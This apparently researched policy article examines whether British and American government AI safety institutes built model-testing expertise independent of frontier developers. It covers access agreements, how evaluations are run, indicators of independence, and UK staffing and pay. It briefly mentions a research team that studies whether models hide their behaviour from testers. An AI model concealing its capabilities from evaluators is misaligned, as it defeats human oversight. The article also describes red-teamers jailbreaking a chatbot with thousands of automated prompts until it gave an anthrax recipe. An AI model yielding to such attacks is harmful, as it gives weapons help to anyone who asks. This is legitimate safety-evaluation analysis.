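# Whether Government AI Safety Institutes Built Expertise Independent of Frontier Developers

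## What the government institutes are and how they test models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and studies the harm they might do. Its staff try to find out, for example, whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The first two institutes date from November 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American institute is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has had three names, most recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

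The models come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model before release.

### What a developer knows that outsiders do not

A developer knows what text and code a model was trained on, and therefore whether the training data may have included the questions in a public test. It runs its own safety tests and chooses which results to publish. It also has versions of the model that it never releases to the public. The public version refuses many dangerous requests because of its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitors meant to stop it from helping with harm. A "helpful-only" version lacks the training to refuse. Someone with only the public version will struggle to tell whether the model can't explain how to grow a pathogen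 or can but refuses.

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, stated that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the top companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. DSIT blamed these "insight gaps" on technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns.

Some people conclude from this gap that only developers can say what safe practice is. They argue that a rule-maker who cannot see the tests has to guess or copy what the companies already do, so the companies may as well write the standards. US policy in 2026 leaned this way. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that described the industry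 as largely entrusted to police itself. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that the companies had promised internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by their boards.

Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said in October 2023 that he would not "rush to regulate" AI because nobody yet understood it well enough to write sensible laws for it. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that this view was overly bleak and ignored years of research into how AI works and what risks it carries.

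But in the same speech (posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*), Sunak said that only developers were testing the safety of AI, that competition gave them an incentive to build the best models fastest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that developers themselves do not always fully understand what their models could become capable of. This is a stronger objection to leaving testing to developers than the homework remark. If a company has to test its finished model to learn what it can do, then much of its knowledge comes from testing, and a skilled outsider with the same model could learn the same things. DSIT also pointed out that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that some tests require secret knowledge about weapons which only governments hold.

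The argument is weaker than it looks, but it still has some force, because an outsider needs the model, the skill and the time to test it. A government may get all three, or it may get access to the model and still rely on the company for the test questions, the tools and the interpretation of the results.

### Two bodies and their changes of name

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023. The government made the technology investor Ian Hogarth its chair in June and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Markson, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*). Sunak announced a permanent successor on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, as he closed the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT gave the institute three functions: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research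 and passing information between companies, governments and the public. DSIT also said the institute would not be a regulator, take responsibility for decisions to release a model or declare any system "safe".

A year later Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. In February 2025 "Safety" in the institute's name became "Security". In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described the institute as having no direct regulatory powers.

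Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute the day before the British launch, following an executive order by President Biden. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called this a sharp departure, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the primary role as largely unchanged. Both descriptions fit, because the centre kept signing voluntary agreements and testing models while its stated purpose shifted towards American competitiveness and the dangers of foreign AI.

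The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, after Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now opens by describing the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government, a phrase the Commerce Department was already using in 2025. The centre's duties include unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessments of rival countries' models. NIST also expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same office therefore tests the companies and represents their interests abroad.

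The UK institute has no such duty of advocacy, but it is also close to the companies. It says its collaborations with developers give it "privileged access" to how they build their models, and that it supports their decisions on safety.

### Access by agreement

The institutes test models before release only when companies agree to it. At Bletchley, Sunak announced what he called a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models together before release. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reported that the agreement was voluntary and that Sunak expected binding requirements to be necessary at some point.

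The first American agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

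On 5 May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. Transformer reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation. The UK institute also announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May, and it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

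In June 2026 Trump created a second American channel with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, security agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and any model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive the model. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which names NIST among the agencies that build the benchmark. The order rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", in a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

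Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The terms on which companies take part were also hard to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text of the testing framework it finalised in August.

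Because access is voluntary, a company that dislikes how one test went can decline the next, which gives an institute a reason to be tactful about its findings. This pressure does not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The US centre could assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in 2026 without its maker's cooperation.

### A pre-deployment test, step by step

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model before its public release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, is the fullest public description of such a test. The steps below follow it except where another source is named.

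The institute starts preparing before it receives the model. It picks models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. Its staff write the tasks, scoring rules and analysis plan in advance, and they draft the form of the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Medical researchers do something similar when they preregister a study, committing to a method before they see the data. Staff leave the final prompts open because these depend on how the model behaves. Each company and each test gets a code name, and only staff on a named list see the material. At this stage the institute needs only the company's consent and a date.

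It needs far more once access begins. The institute's list of requirements has on it:

- the helpful-only version as well as the version the public will get
- a way to switch the safeguards on and off
- the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on particular tasks
- regular talks with the engineers who know the model best
- the company's internal test results, for calibration

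The institute also wants guarantees that the company will not log its test questions, because the company could then train on them. Training data is not on the list. In the US, NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, without specifying how often.

Testing then proceeds in tiers. The first consists of automated question sets and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. In a typical agent task, the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". This tier takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand and inventing new attacks on its safeguards. The top tier can take several weeks. Outside specialists probe the model at length, and the institute may run an "uplift"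 study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and admitted it did not know how often a reassuring result in a lower tier would hold up in a higher one. The company controls the schedule, and one idea for easing the time pressure was to do most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model close enough to the final one, though the institute had no settled definition of "close enough".

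Every tier of testing involves elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a good one. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as how random the answers are, fine-tune the model and break its safeguards. They also build an agent scaffold, which is software that lets the model use files or the internet and try again after an error. They tune all this on one set of tasks and measure on another so that the scores aren't inflated. The institute still said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a determined attacker would get out of a model. A developer's head start puts outside testers at the greatest disadvantage here, because a low score may mean either a weak model or weak elicitation. The quickest way for an institute to tell which is to ask the company what results its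 own staff got.

The institute does more of the scoring itself. Capture-the-flag tasks are scored automatically by whether the model finds the flag. For open-ended questions, domain experts write a marking guide, a language model applies it, and the institute checks those marks against marks from human experts. Staff can give partial credit for incomplete solutions to see when a model is approaching a dangerous ability. They then compare the model's score with scores from people or earlier models.

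The institute gives its findings to the developer before a model's release. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the findings come without any warranty and that the release decision stays with the company. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies and the institute use the findings to strengthen safeguards. Usually only the company can show whether it acted on a particular finding.

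The institutes do not have to publish their results. In 2024 UK AISI said it would publish only some of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests. Another reason, according to Ilott and Leung, is that the results often contain sensitive material. By the time UK AISI published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 models and had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. The US centre stopped publishing its assessments for a time in 2026. Outsiders can therefore see only part of either body's work.

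### System cards

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its own safety tests and their results. It is a good comparison for a government finding because it covers the same model at about the same date and records the developer's claims. If an institute reports something that the card lacks, the institute has probably learned something for itself, or at least made public what the company had not.

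Government findings also appear in the card. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none from the US centre. That is some evidence that the British testers find things the companies want to know about. It is weaker evidence that the American testers don't, because their findings may be classified. The developer also writes the card and may have left out findings the US centre gave it.

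The UK institute asks for the company's internal results so that it can calibrate its own. This makes sense if the aim is a good test, but it means that when the institute's number matches the one in the company's card, the institute may have known what number to expect.

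## Signs that a government evaluator has expertise of its own

A government institute that runs a company's own tests with the company's software may learn nothing the developer didn't already know. Judging whether its staff have expertise of their own requires looking at who does the work, what tools they use, and how their findings compare with the developer's. "Independent expertise" also covers several qualities that an institute can have separately.

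### Expertise, independence and power

Expertise is the ability to find out what a model can do. Independence of judgement is the freedom to choose what to test, interpret the results and report them without pressure from the developer. Power is the ability to act on a finding, for example by delaying a release or making a company fix a fault. A company's own test team has expertise, but its employer decides what it may publish. A university group may be free to say anything about a new model but lack the skill to test it well.

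Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, gave a stricter definition of independent evaluation. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report without undue influence from developers or whoever supplies their computers and funds. They must also have the means to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep testing. The definition requires all of these conditions, but it doesn't require evaluators to have power over the developer.

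Independence also comes in degrees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "assurance levels" for outside audits of AI companies, ranked largely by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want auditors to set their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company picked.

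UK AISI says outside testers are independent in that they often have no conflicts of interest and can choose which risks to test for. It also says the science is too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants agreed that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. This raises an objection to the UK institute's own role, because it helps companies strengthen their safeguards and also tests those safeguards. It takes no fee that would give it a commercial reason to be lenient, but its staff may end up judging work they helped with.

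Neither institute can force a developer to act on a finding, so *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the UK institute "failing" on the capacity to correct what goes wrong. It rated the institute "adequate" on accountability because the institute publishes reports and open software.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, gave arguments for and against combining testing and regulation. An institute is better placed to work with companies if another agency regulates them, but an agency that does both may write technically sounder rules. The paper also reported a worry that a close, voluntary relationship with industry reduces a government's appetite for any regulation. Regulatory power would certainly help an institute get access to a model, but its staff would still need to know what to look for, as the history of aircraft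 certification shows.

### The FAA and Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep an airliner out of service until it is satisfied with the design. It doesn't have the staff to check every part, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of the work on its behalf. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated how the FAA had certified the aircraft and overseen Boeing.

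The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian. They dealt with a Boeing unit of 1,500 people that did most of the certification work. Insurance Journal (2021) reported the inspector general's finding that FAA officials had not received details of some design changes, and that the agency lacked the expertise and staff to oversee the company's approvals properly. Yet the FAA and Boeing had followed the established processes. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that limits in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes. The FAA could have demanded more information about MCAS, but a regulator needs to know that software is important before it can ask the right questions about it.

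AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general credited the FAA with an "admirable safety record" over decades but criticised it for failing to aim its oversight at the areas of highest risk. Delegating work to companies probably works well for parts that both sides understand. It is much more dangerous for something new that only the company understands, which is the situation a government institute faces with almost every frontier model.

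The FAA's remedy was to add expertise to the power it already had. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency ordered its teams in October 2021 to assign staff with suitable expertise as advisers to the offices overseeing Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. FAA employees now approve or reject new members of the company units that certify aircraft designs, and a permanent office oversees this delegation. By contrast, governments created AI institutes to gain expertise but gave them almost no power.

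### Seven indicators

Outsiders can at least partly observe seven things that bear on an institute's expertise and independence.

| Indicator | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | People who have built or attacked advanced models and who stay through several generations of them | Short secondments, empty senior posts, knowledge that leaves with one or two people |
| Tests and software | Tasks and tools that the staff wrote and other testers adopt | Public benchmarks only, or the developer's own tests |
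| Running the model | Staff run the tests themselves and can repeat them later | The developer runs the tests and sends the results |
| Elicitation | Scores that match or beat the developer's on the same tasks | Scores that regularly fall short of the developer's |
| Contradiction | Some findings that conflict with the developer's claims | Agreement on every model, year after year |
| Publication | The institute decides what to publish and when | The developer or a minister can stop a report |
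| Money | A public budget that lasts several years | Reliance on free computing or other gifts from companies |

Each of these signs can be hard to interpret. Tests written in house are valuable partly because nobody else has seen them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the institutes' own International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private so that models cannot train on them. Unpublished tests, called held-out tests, take time and money to write. Scale AI, a company that sells model testing and worked with the US institute, argued that an in-house testing infrastructure would be "costly and time-consuming" for a government. That may be true, but Scale AI had a commercial interest in saying so. Under its arrangement with the US institute, developers could choose whether to share their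 results with the government.

An institute that writes good tasks may also not be able to run them. In a 2025 joint exercise of the network, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. The leading institutes ran and scored the Kenyan tasks with their own tools. Canada's institute has no documented runs either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which institutes have them. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. An institute has the reverse weakness if its staff run tests that others designed and have no say over what the tests measure.

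No government can run a closed model entirely without its developer, because the developer keeps the model's parameters. A realistic standard therefore requires less than full independence. Adan and colleagues summarise a 2025 standard, AEF-1, which requires that evaluators have at least open-ended use of the model, enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators and developers should agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict access once evaluators start following up a worrying result.

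Elicitation is probably the most informative of the seven signs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. Testing an AI model, however, takes skill close to its developers'. A score below the developer's suggests that the institute lacks that skill, while a higher score is strong evidence of expertise, because careless work seldom raises a score. But the network's guidance warns that elicitation can also overfit, meaning that testers tune their prompts so closely to particular tasks that the score exaggerates what the model can do elsewhere. The institute and the developer must also mark answers the same way, though their prompts may differ if each is trying to get the model's best performance.

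To judge whether an evaluator's funding is its own, Adan and colleagues ask whether the provider can withdraw it at will. They count philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own for the period of the grant and free credits from a technology company as only partly so. A tax-funded institute easily passes this test. It also avoids a problem private assessors face, since their charitable funding is unpredictable and insufficient, according to a Tech Policy Press article proposing that AI companies pay into a common fund. But a secure budget doesn't give an institute access to the models, so the pressure to be tactful that comes with voluntary access remains.

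### Hiring from AI companies

Staff who come from AI companies could be evidence of either expertise or dependence. The argument for hiring them is that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according to an article in Fortune (2026), and that people learn elicitation mainly by working with large models. Someone who recently wrote tests at a developer knows which prompts raise a score and what a system card is likely to leave out. An institute without such people has to ask the developer, which puts it in the same position as the 25 engineers and project managers at the FAA. Financial regulators hire from banks for much the same reason.

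However, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warn of a "monoculture" in their ideas about risk. Kalkar and colleagues compare the problem with forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because even an honest expert's expectations can affect which evidence the expert notices. Former employees may also have more ordinary conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the company or hoping to return.

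People who leave a company to test its models for a government may be among its sharper critics, so the worry about their outlook is easy to overstate. But critics and defenders from the same laboratories can agree on which dangers deserve attention. Both may think first of advanced hacking and biological weapons and overlook the everyday fraud that Kenya's staff chose to test. Hiring from companies therefore helps much more with measuring how well a model does a given task than with deciding which tasks to set.

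It makes sense for an institute to hire experts both from AI companies and from elsewhere. Governments can recruit from their security agencies, and CEPA, a think tank, notes that institutes have access to national security information that developers lack. Hiring only from AI companies would be a warning sign, but an institute that hired no one from them would probably struggle to match the developers' scores.

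Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce the risk that remains. Kalkar and colleagues endorse AEF-1's rule that people should not evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family own shares. Brundage and colleagues recommend "cooling-off periods" for people who move in either direction between industry and auditing. A long wait would waste much of a recruit's expertise, because knowledge of the newest models goes out of date within months. Barring recruits only from tests of their former employer's models would preserve more of that expertise.

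### Four labels for a finding

A government finding can relate to the developer's published results in four ways. The institute *repeated* the developer's result if it ran the same test and got the same answer. It *confirmed* the result if it got the same answer with a test of its own. It *added* something if it reported a result that the developer had not published. It *contradicted* the developer if the two results conflict.

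Suppose a developer releases a model with a system card reporting that it solved 40 of 100 short hacking tasks with one attempt at each, and failed all ten attempts at a long simulated attack on a company network. The card concludes that the model cannot carry out such an attack.

The institute first runs the same 100 tasks with the developer's agent scaffold, and the model solves 41, which matches the developer's result. This shows that the developer reported its score honestly, but if the scaffold was poor, both scores are too low.

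Next the institute's staff write 50 held-out tasks of similar difficulty and build their own scaffold. The model solves 21 of them (42%), which supports the claim, but only weakly because the tests are small. If both sets are random samples of the same kind of task, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 17 percentage points between the two scores, so a score of 30% would also have counted as agreement.

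The staff then give the model ten attempts at each of their 50 tasks, and it solves 35 of them at least once. Testers call this share, here 70%, Pass@10. The developer published only the single-attempt score of 40%, which isn't enough to calculate Pass@10. If the model had the same chance *p* of solving every task on every attempt, its Pass@10 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which for *p* = 0.4 is over 99%. If it always solved the same 40% of tasks and no others, its Pass@10 would be 40%. The institute's result therefore adds information, and it matters because a real attacker can usually try again.

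Finally, the staff improve the scaffold for the long network attack, and the model succeeds in three attempts out of ten. One genuine success is enough to refute the card's "cannot". The developer may still have counted correctly, because a model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and the developer's weaker scaffold may explain the rest of the difference.

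The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists confirmation, robustness and supplementation as the purposes of third-party assessment. Robustness means that an outsider's separate methods make a result more reliable, and supplementation means that outsiders bring expertise the company lacks. These correspond roughly to confirming and adding. The Forum doesn't list contradiction, although a test meant to confirm a claim can also refute it.

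### Where the labels mislead

A result that matches the company's is the hardest to interpret, because an institute that has seen the company's figure may stop improving its test once its own result agrees. A match is stronger evidence if the staff recorded their own score before they saw the company's. Even a test that a government runs itself may not be independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, which were part of the work to return the 737 MAX to service.

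Forensic laboratories partly solve this problem with proficiency tests. Kalkar and colleagues describe tests in which examiners receive simulated cases, sometimes mixed into their routine work so that they don't know which are real. An AI institute could similarly ask its staff to find an ability deliberately hidden in a model. If they found it without help, their agreement with developers on other models would be more convincing.

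A finding that appears only in an institute's report may not be new, since the developer may have found the same thing months earlier and left it out of the model's card. The institute's results may also seem to contradict the developer's because the institute tested an early version and the developer reported on the finished one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, would have evaluators state whether their results come from the released model.

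An institute's silence is also ambiguous. An institute that publishes nothing about a model may have found nothing, run out of time, never received the model, or found something it could not publish. *Evaluation Cards* calls the last possibility the "file-drawer" risk. There can be good reasons to withhold findings. In an account of the network's discussions, UK AISI describes a tension between openness about methods and the need to stop others from reproducing dangerous abilities. But according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the UK institute does not have to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access, so a refusal can look just like a test that found no problem.

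Kalkar and colleagues propose two rules for licensed private evaluators that would also suit governments. After every evaluation, the evaluators should publish a short statement of what they tested, the overall result and its limits, even if the details stay secret. They should also be free to report "insufficient evidence", so that a company gains nothing by withholding access.

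## The UK institute: staff, pay and hiring from AI companies

The UK institute grew from a small research team in autumn 2023 to more than 100 technical staff in 2026. It recruited from universities, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies whose models it tests. Its pay is low by those companies' standards, and it has changed directors twice since mid-2025.

### Headcount

In its first eleven weeks, up to September 2023, the taskforce that became the institute recruited professors from Cambridge and Oxford and formed an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the dated announcements on the AI Security Institute's website. By the end of October it had hired leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI models, and had tripled the capacity of its research team. Another 23 researchers had joined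 by February 2024, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. In May 2024 the institute reported having more than 30 researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, partly to hire there.

By June 2026 UK AISI had over 100 technical staff, about three times as many as two years earlier. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the total staff at roughly 100, but that probably covers only the researchers, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the appointment of one of the institute's strategists, described growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years.

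The institute therefore has about four times as many technical staff as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, but they have to cover several developers and subjects as different as hacking, biology and persuasion.

### Budget

The government gave the institute £240m in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute puts its funding at £66m per financial year, and at that rate £240m would last a little over three and a half years. Ministers promised a further £120m on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

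In May 2026, The New York Times put the institute's government backing at £360m. The newspaper most likely also counted money from the institute's first two years. The total equals the £240m plus the £120m, but ministers announced the second sum five months after the article appeared. The annual figure of £66m is more useful for comparisons. At the newspaper's exchange rate, it is about $88m, nearly nine times the roughly $10m that the US centre was due to receive in 2026.

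techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, had lobbied for the increase. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120m a "welcome win" and described the institute as a source of real technical expertise that gives Britain credibility abroad. The industry has reason to want a better-funded institute, because it tests models for free and can't stop a release, so developers get expert help at little risk. The industry's support is some evidence that the institute is competent, but little evidence of whether it is tough.

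The same Budget also included funding for a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The government is spending £165m on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200m in model credits and access. The initiative is separate from the institute, which would lose some of its financial independence if it came to rely on similar contributions.

### Pay

The institute publishes its pay bands. The table shows those in *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advert for researchers who attack models' safeguards.

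| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The technical allowance raises pay well above the base salary of each grade, and at the top of the scale it makes up nearly half the total. These jobs fall outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data staff. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at Level 7. The New York Times also reported the £145,000 ceiling and noted that it doesn't apply to senior leaders.

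Few recruits start at the top of the pay scale. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* in a team that studies whether models can hide their behaviour from testers. It expected to fill the post at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. Between June and September the institute raised base salaries by 4 to 7 per cent and cut allowances by the same number of pounds. A new recruit's total salary in each of the five bands stayed the same, and only the employer's pension contribution rose, by roughly £800 to £1,000 a year.

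Developers pay far more, at least to the people they want most. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. The institute pays at most about $195,000, so even a $2m package would be about ten times as much. The comparison is rough because such a package may cover several years and include shares. Many developer employees earn much less, so the gap for an ordinary engineer is probably smaller but still large.

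The institute can instead offer unusual work. Its researchers get models from several companies before release, whereas a researcher at OpenAI normally sees only OpenAI's unreleased models. The June advert describes "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs", which are the working that models write out before they answer. Researchers who compare these traces across companies may learn things that no single developer knows. The institute also promises freedom from "product pressure" and chances to publish.

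These attractions have drawn at least some strong people. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and he now helps lead the Misuse Red Team. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts question a chatbot about making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. Davies's team also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Both attacks show that the institute can do skilled elicitation despite its salaries.

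It is unclear how long such people stay. Some staff describe the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Regular hiring from developers could keep the institute's skills current, but a researcher who leaves after two years takes away knowledge of how the institute's tests work and why earlier models passed or failed them.

### Who runs the institute

The directors have come from government or politics, and many of the senior scientists have come from AI companies. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked on Brexit, on Covid strategy and in the prime minister's private office (official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). In August 2025 he was promoted to interim director general for AI in DSIT, where he was responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute. He now leads the government's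 AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the choice would strengthen the institute's focus on national security and its ties to the intelligence agencies. Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and Henry de Zoete took over as director.

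De Zoete founded a technology start-up, Look After My Bills. He had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024, and in that role led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Before that he was a special adviser to the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). His appointment under a Labour government suggests that support for the institute crosses party lines.

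Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. UKTN presented him as a newcomer, but his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams. He therefore provides some continuity at an institute that had three directors in little more than a year. By the end of November 2026 he and de Zoete seemed to share the leadership, since the institute described both as its "Directors" when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

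The institute's website in mid-2026 listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Between them they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. From August 2025 she split her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she was the prime minister's AI adviser, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

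Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser for the prime minister but named no successor as chief technology officer.

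The advantage of this division of labour is that the director, who answers to ministers, has no former colleagues at a developer to protect. But a director who has not built models has to rely on scientists who do have such colleagues, so losing the chief technology officer or the chief scientist would harm the institute's expertise more than changing its director.

### Reorganisation

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent department, DSIT, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The risk is greater for people with offers from AI companies than for most officials. In the same article Matt Clifford, a former AI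 adviser to the prime minister, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time.

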